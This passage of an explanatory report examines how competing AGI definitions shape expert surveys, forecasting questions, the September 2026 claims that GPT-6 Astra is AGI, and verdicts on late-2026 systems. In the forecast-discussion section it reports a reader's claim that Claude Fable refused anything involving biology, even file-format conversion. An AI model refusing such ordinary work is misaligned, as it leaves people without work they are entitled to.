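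| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Lists the tasks, but sets the pass mark at mastery instead of a measured human score |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | Gives a percentile for each faculty; leaves the country blank |
| ARC Prize | People who completed each level | Uses measured results from 458 people in one city |

Burnell and colleagues' design is the best of these. An evaluator who named a country and a year could carry it out, and two evaluators who did so would probably get similar results. But it compares systems with the wrong people for an employer's purposes, since beating 90% of these adults at reasoning doesn't show that a system can replace a bookkeeper.

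GPT-5's total of 57 points would have been a poor guide to its work. In the same year, it matched or beat experts on 39% of GDPval's tasks and succeeded on 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and no single total could have predicted both results. Its scores for separate abilities are a better guide because they help explain the failures. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, and agents often failed the freelance projects because they couldn't see what was wrong with their own designs. Burnell and colleagues recommend using ability tests to explain failures, but say they can't replace tests of the actual work.

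Strong learning scores don't guarantee good work either. A month after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, it met only 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for its own employees' work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, which would have allowed a broader comparison. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, Epoch's tasks required judgement about what readers want.

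An employer can test AI better with a week of the firm's own work than with any profile of abilities. The profile is more useful to a forecaster, because nobody can run a trial in every occupation. If weak long-term memory storage is what keeps AI out of jobs that take months to learn, a sudden rise in that score could give warning before any firm had replaced anyone. The O*NET database already rates how much each occupation depends on abilities such as memory and hearing, so a forecaster could estimate which jobs a given improvement would affect.

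Such estimates would be rough. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. O*NET's ratings also describe what a job requires of people, but Davis notes that new technology often changes the whole process instead of copying the worker. A bookkeeper needs a good memory to keep track of which clients pay late, but accounting software can look that up.

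## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and verdicts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend partly on how the forecaster defines it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the two groups' answers were 69 years apart.

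### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The first group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second group estimated the arrival of "full automation of labor", when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

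Half the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

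This gap is hard to defend logically. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation. A job can be harder than its tasks taken one at a time, but coordinating those tasks is also something people do at work, so "every task" ought to include it. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, and certainly not two generations later.

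Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gap. Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so the pessimists are unlikely to have ended up in one group, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have forecast when employers would use the machines, even though they were told not to.

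The lead-up to the question also differed between the groups. Before estimating full automation, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, people will probably give a later date for all jobs. The category they named most often, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work. That looks like a poor guess now that AI does so well at programming and mathematics.

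*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on an earlier survey from 2019, suggests that the researchers responded more to the wording of the standard than to how high it was. It used one of the most exact work criteria available. Machines had to be "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one in 2019. The tasks came from O*NET's list, excluding those that law or custom reserves for humans. This definition specifies the task set, comparison group, percentile, coverage and date, and "collectively" means that many separate systems may share the work.

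Covering 90% of tasks is a much lower standard than "every task better and more cheaply". Yet the researchers' forecast for it was 2060, almost the same as the forecasts for the stricter wording, which were 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Lowering the coverage from all tasks to 90% apparently made no difference, but changing "tasks" to "occupations" shifted the forecast by about a lifetime. The comparison is rough because different people answered in different years.

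Forecasts varied with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

The 2047 date deserves little weight today because the same researchers were far off on mathematics. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis after three. Their forecast that machines would be able to fold laundry within ten years may turn out about right. The effect of the wording is still a warning for anyone who writes a new survey.

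### Questions that somebody can settle

Unlike a survey, a forecasting site eventually has to resolve each question, which means someone must rule on what happened.

Vague predictions are hard to resolve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent AI predictions, five of which had been settled by early September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the organisers publish the score needed. The four failures include Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Many companies did use agents that year, so the verdict depends on what "join" means.

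Metaculus, a site where people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, tried to avoid this by replacing AGI with a bundle of tests. Since 2020 it has asked when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

1. Pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
2. Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions, when fitted with suitable robot hands.
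3. Answer 90% of a large set of exam questions correctly, with at least 75% in every subject.
4. Solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews at the first attempt.

Nobody does any of these tasks for a living. A developer could pass by training a robot on model kits and connecting it to a good chatbot, and the system might still be unable to keep a month-long project on course. The question would then resolve yes on AGI's arrival, even though a clerk's job was as safe as before.

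The question could also resolve years late. A capable system doesn't count until somebody organises the tests, and few companies have a commercial reason to have an AI build a model Ferrari. Because the system must pass every test, the date depends on the one it passes last. Suppose forecasters expect AI to manage the conversation, the exam and the programming by 2026 but the model car only in 2032. Their forecast for "AGI" then depends on robotics, and a breakthrough there would bring it forward by years even if AI got no better at office work.

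The remote-hiring question, the draft under which AGI has arrived once employers generally prefer an AI for remote positions, is much closer to what people mean by a knowledge-work standard. Its weakness is different, because employers change what they hire for. For example, there might be 100 remote posts, all filled by people. If AI then becomes so cheap that firms create 200 small new posts for it, such as sorting the overnight email, that were never worth a salary, employers will prefer AI for 200 of 300 posts, or 67%, without having replaced anyone.

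The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If AI takes over 70 of the original 100 posts, firms may stop advertising those posts and buy the software instead. The remaining 30 advertisements would all be for work in which employers still want a person, so a count of advertisements would show employers preferring humans in every case. Fixing the list of posts at a set date, as the 2019 survey did with O*NET tasks, could avoid both errors.

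The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is even harder to resolve. No company is likely to face a real choice between its software engineers and its AI, so someone would have to ask managers which they would choose, and the managers might not know.

### A forecast that separates ability from use

For his forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately estimates how long it will take from that point until AI actually does half of them, and until AI clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields.

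| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Delay until AI does half of them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No estimate |
| Delay until AI surpasses top geniuses | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

Alexander argues that AI is already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. It falls short, he says, because it gets confused, shows little initiative, misjudges its situation and makes things up. He expects these faults to shrink about as quickly as time horizons grow. His main reasons for a later date are that AI may need a kind of continuous learning that written notes can't replace, and that a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow research.

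The ten-year delay is based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Alexander halves this because AI has spread faster so far. AI could also help with its own adoption, such as by connecting itself to a firm's systems and training the staff, but regulation could delay it for much longer. He acknowledges that the analogy is loose. On these numbers, AI would probably outdo the best human minds before it had taken over half of ordinary office work.

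Adding the two medians gives 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, but Alexander's most likely scenario is faster, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. These forecasts are consistent because his probabilities have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median well past the most likely year.

Some of Alexander's readers missed the distinction between ability and use. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten took his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year, and proposed a bet at three to one. Those are fair odds for a 25% chance, but Alexander's forecast was about when AI would be able to do the work. Another reader multiplied that 25% by the 25% chance of a delay under three years, and got a one in sixteen chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030, which makes the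 fair odds fifteen to one.

One in sixteen is, if anything, too low, because it leaves out other routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a two-year delay. The figure is also correct only if the two events are independent, and very fast progress would probably make both more likely.

The readers disagreed about whether the threshold had already been passed. One thought Claude Fable met it. Another replied that it "trivially" did not, because it refused anything to do with biology, even converting one file format to another. The definition has to specify whether a system's safety restrictions stay on during the test. A system may be able to do work it refuses, and a developer could quickly remove the restriction, but an employer who needs a biologist can't use the system while it refuses.

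### A forecast that moved within three months

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues had become more worried about their method, which relied on METR's time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

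In November METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, and even he had given only even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all consider 2027 likely, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They reached this by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
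| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 |
| A straight-line projection of AI's judgement in choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| A projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A projection of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods counts for less because most of them rely on data about one company. The earliest date is also the most doubtful. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that happened to match means relying on unlikely results from a model that had just been wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't confidently explain why it was wrong. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. The move towards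 earlier dates seems well founded, but there isn't a good basis for choosing between February 2027 and mid-2028.

They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Their higher threshold should make their probability lower, so the definition can't explain why it is higher. New evidence is the likelier reason, since Alexander wrote five months earlier and said that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project. A reader who saw only two numbers for "AGI by 2027", without the definitions, couldn't tell whether the definitions explained the difference.

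### What Brockman and Huang said in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week news outlets disagreed about whether the company had declared that AGI existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a call with reporters on the day of the release by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), which follows a report in Business Insider, he thought people would look back on roughly this time as when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

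A reporter then asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Brockman replied, without saying yes, that AGI was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of an idea for its mission.

Brockman was vaguer in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI a "blurry thing" and admitted that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

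Brockman gave a personal opinion that AGI had arrived, or very nearly, and did not measure Astra against any definition. Kagi News (2026), a news digest, reported this as a statement by OpenAI that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, and added the charter's definition as the threshold. Brockman appears to have made no such claim. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, is right that OpenAI made no official declaration, and compares the remark to saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that still lacked many features. That comparison fits "the AGI era" but not "I do think we're there", which is about the present.

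OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic. 凤凰网 reports that on a podcast shortly before, he called AGI a very vaguely defined term and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had already declared AGI once in 2026, when he cited the popularity of AI agents as evidence. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more are on the way. Huang may well believe what he wrote, but his company sells the chips, and Kagi News mentions that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

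Brockman's phrase about "most people's AGI threshold" is the one testable part of this, because it is a claim about people as much as about Astra. A pollster could ask a thousand adults what an AI would have to do to count as AGI, then check how many of their answers Astra satisfies. The result would depend on who answered, since high-school students who think AGI will make whole careers pointless have a much higher threshold in mind than someone who only requires a machine that can talk about anything.

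### Checking the claims against proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, responded on 10 September. It noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's game, Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test.

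Astra's published scores include 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures. None of these benchmarks is an employment test, because each consists of separate tasks and Nilsson asked for jobs. But a system that fails more than half of a set of office procedures is unlikely to be ready for most of the clerical jobs on Nilsson's list, and even less likely to be ready for physical jobs such as roofing.

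The AGI Society also separates Astra from other systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. A claim that a particular model is AGI needs evidence about that model, and the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together rather than evidence that Astra could have found it.

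Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, responded to Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence that AI was general. The tasks range from things an ordinary person does, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours, to professional work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. There is a good case that Astra can do at least two of them, since it excels at unfamiliar games and can turn a written proof into one that a computer can check.

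However, three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. A system must complete at least one of these to reach eight, so hardly any human could pass. The list is a fair reply to Huang, who offered no standard, but failing it doesn't show that a system falls short of an average worker.

Other researchers judged Astra by different standards. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas repeats the argument that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and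 that it lacked a creative spark.

Goertzel meant this as a reservation, but by a work criterion it is high praise, because a system that could do any desk work an experienced AI researcher can do, and faster, would be far ahead of the average knowledge worker. He was presumably speaking only of the work he had tried it on.

A dispute over whether AI has reached AGI can be evidence about the AI only if the people in it are applying the same test. 虎嗅网 overlooks this when it argues that the dispute itself proves AI hasn't crossed the threshold, because crossing it would have ended the argument. Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about what "AGI" means, so unless Astra learned from far less data, they would go on disagreeing whatever else it could do.

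### Verdicts on the systems of late 2026

The evidence is mixed for definitions based on use. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely than others to hire. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below the expected level. That pattern could mean that AI is competing with trained recruits before it competes with experienced staff, but a general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people first.

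The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many human owners lose money on a new shop, so the loss alone is weak evidence. But the AI also fell behind on rent and approved staff leave without question, which an average manager would probably have avoided.

Aguilera Briones found that, on the evidence of 2024 and 2025, a single claim of AGI met some definitions and failed others. The public systems available in early December 2026, mainly Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also meet some definitions and fail others. In the table, "undecided" means that nobody has published a test close enough to the definition to show whether the systems meet it.

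| Definition | Verdict | Main evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | At least 8 of the 22 sample jobs are manual, and robots still fail at simple household tasks | Trials of whole jobs from the list |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met if physical work counts | Jobs that people can do from home earn only 46% of American wages | An agreed measure of "most" |
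| Average employable human, untrained | Met for most skilled tasks at a computer | By February 2026 models matched experienced professionals on separate tasks | Tests of simple things that every adult can do |
| Average employable human, after normal training | Undecided | AI learns new games very efficiently but is weak at learning on the job | A trial in which AI and recruits take the same training |
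| Average knowledge worker, one job | Undecided; plausible for routine jobs | Strong results on documents and data, weaker ones on judgement | Trials lasting months in ordinary offices |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Probably not met | Six leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff | The same trial in a random sample of occupations |
| Drop-in remote worker | Probably not met | Epoch AI would have revised or rejected the models' work | Projects of several weeks with normal supervision |
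| Employers replacing most workers | Not met | Heavy users of AI are more likely to add staff | A way to separate AI's effect from other causes |
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging; Competent undecided | Far above experts in mathematics, below ordinary people at some long or practical tasks | A benchmark that fixes the tasks and the meaning of "most" |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met in 2025 | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 | Scores for any newer model |
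| ARC Prize's definition | Not met | A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but people still find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI | Results on the harder test due in 2027 |
| AI that can automate 95% of remote jobs (TED-AI) | Not met | The group that defined it still places it in the future | A practical way to test so many jobs |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition | Met since 2023 | Chatbots can attempt almost any task in language | None, since it sets no level of performance |
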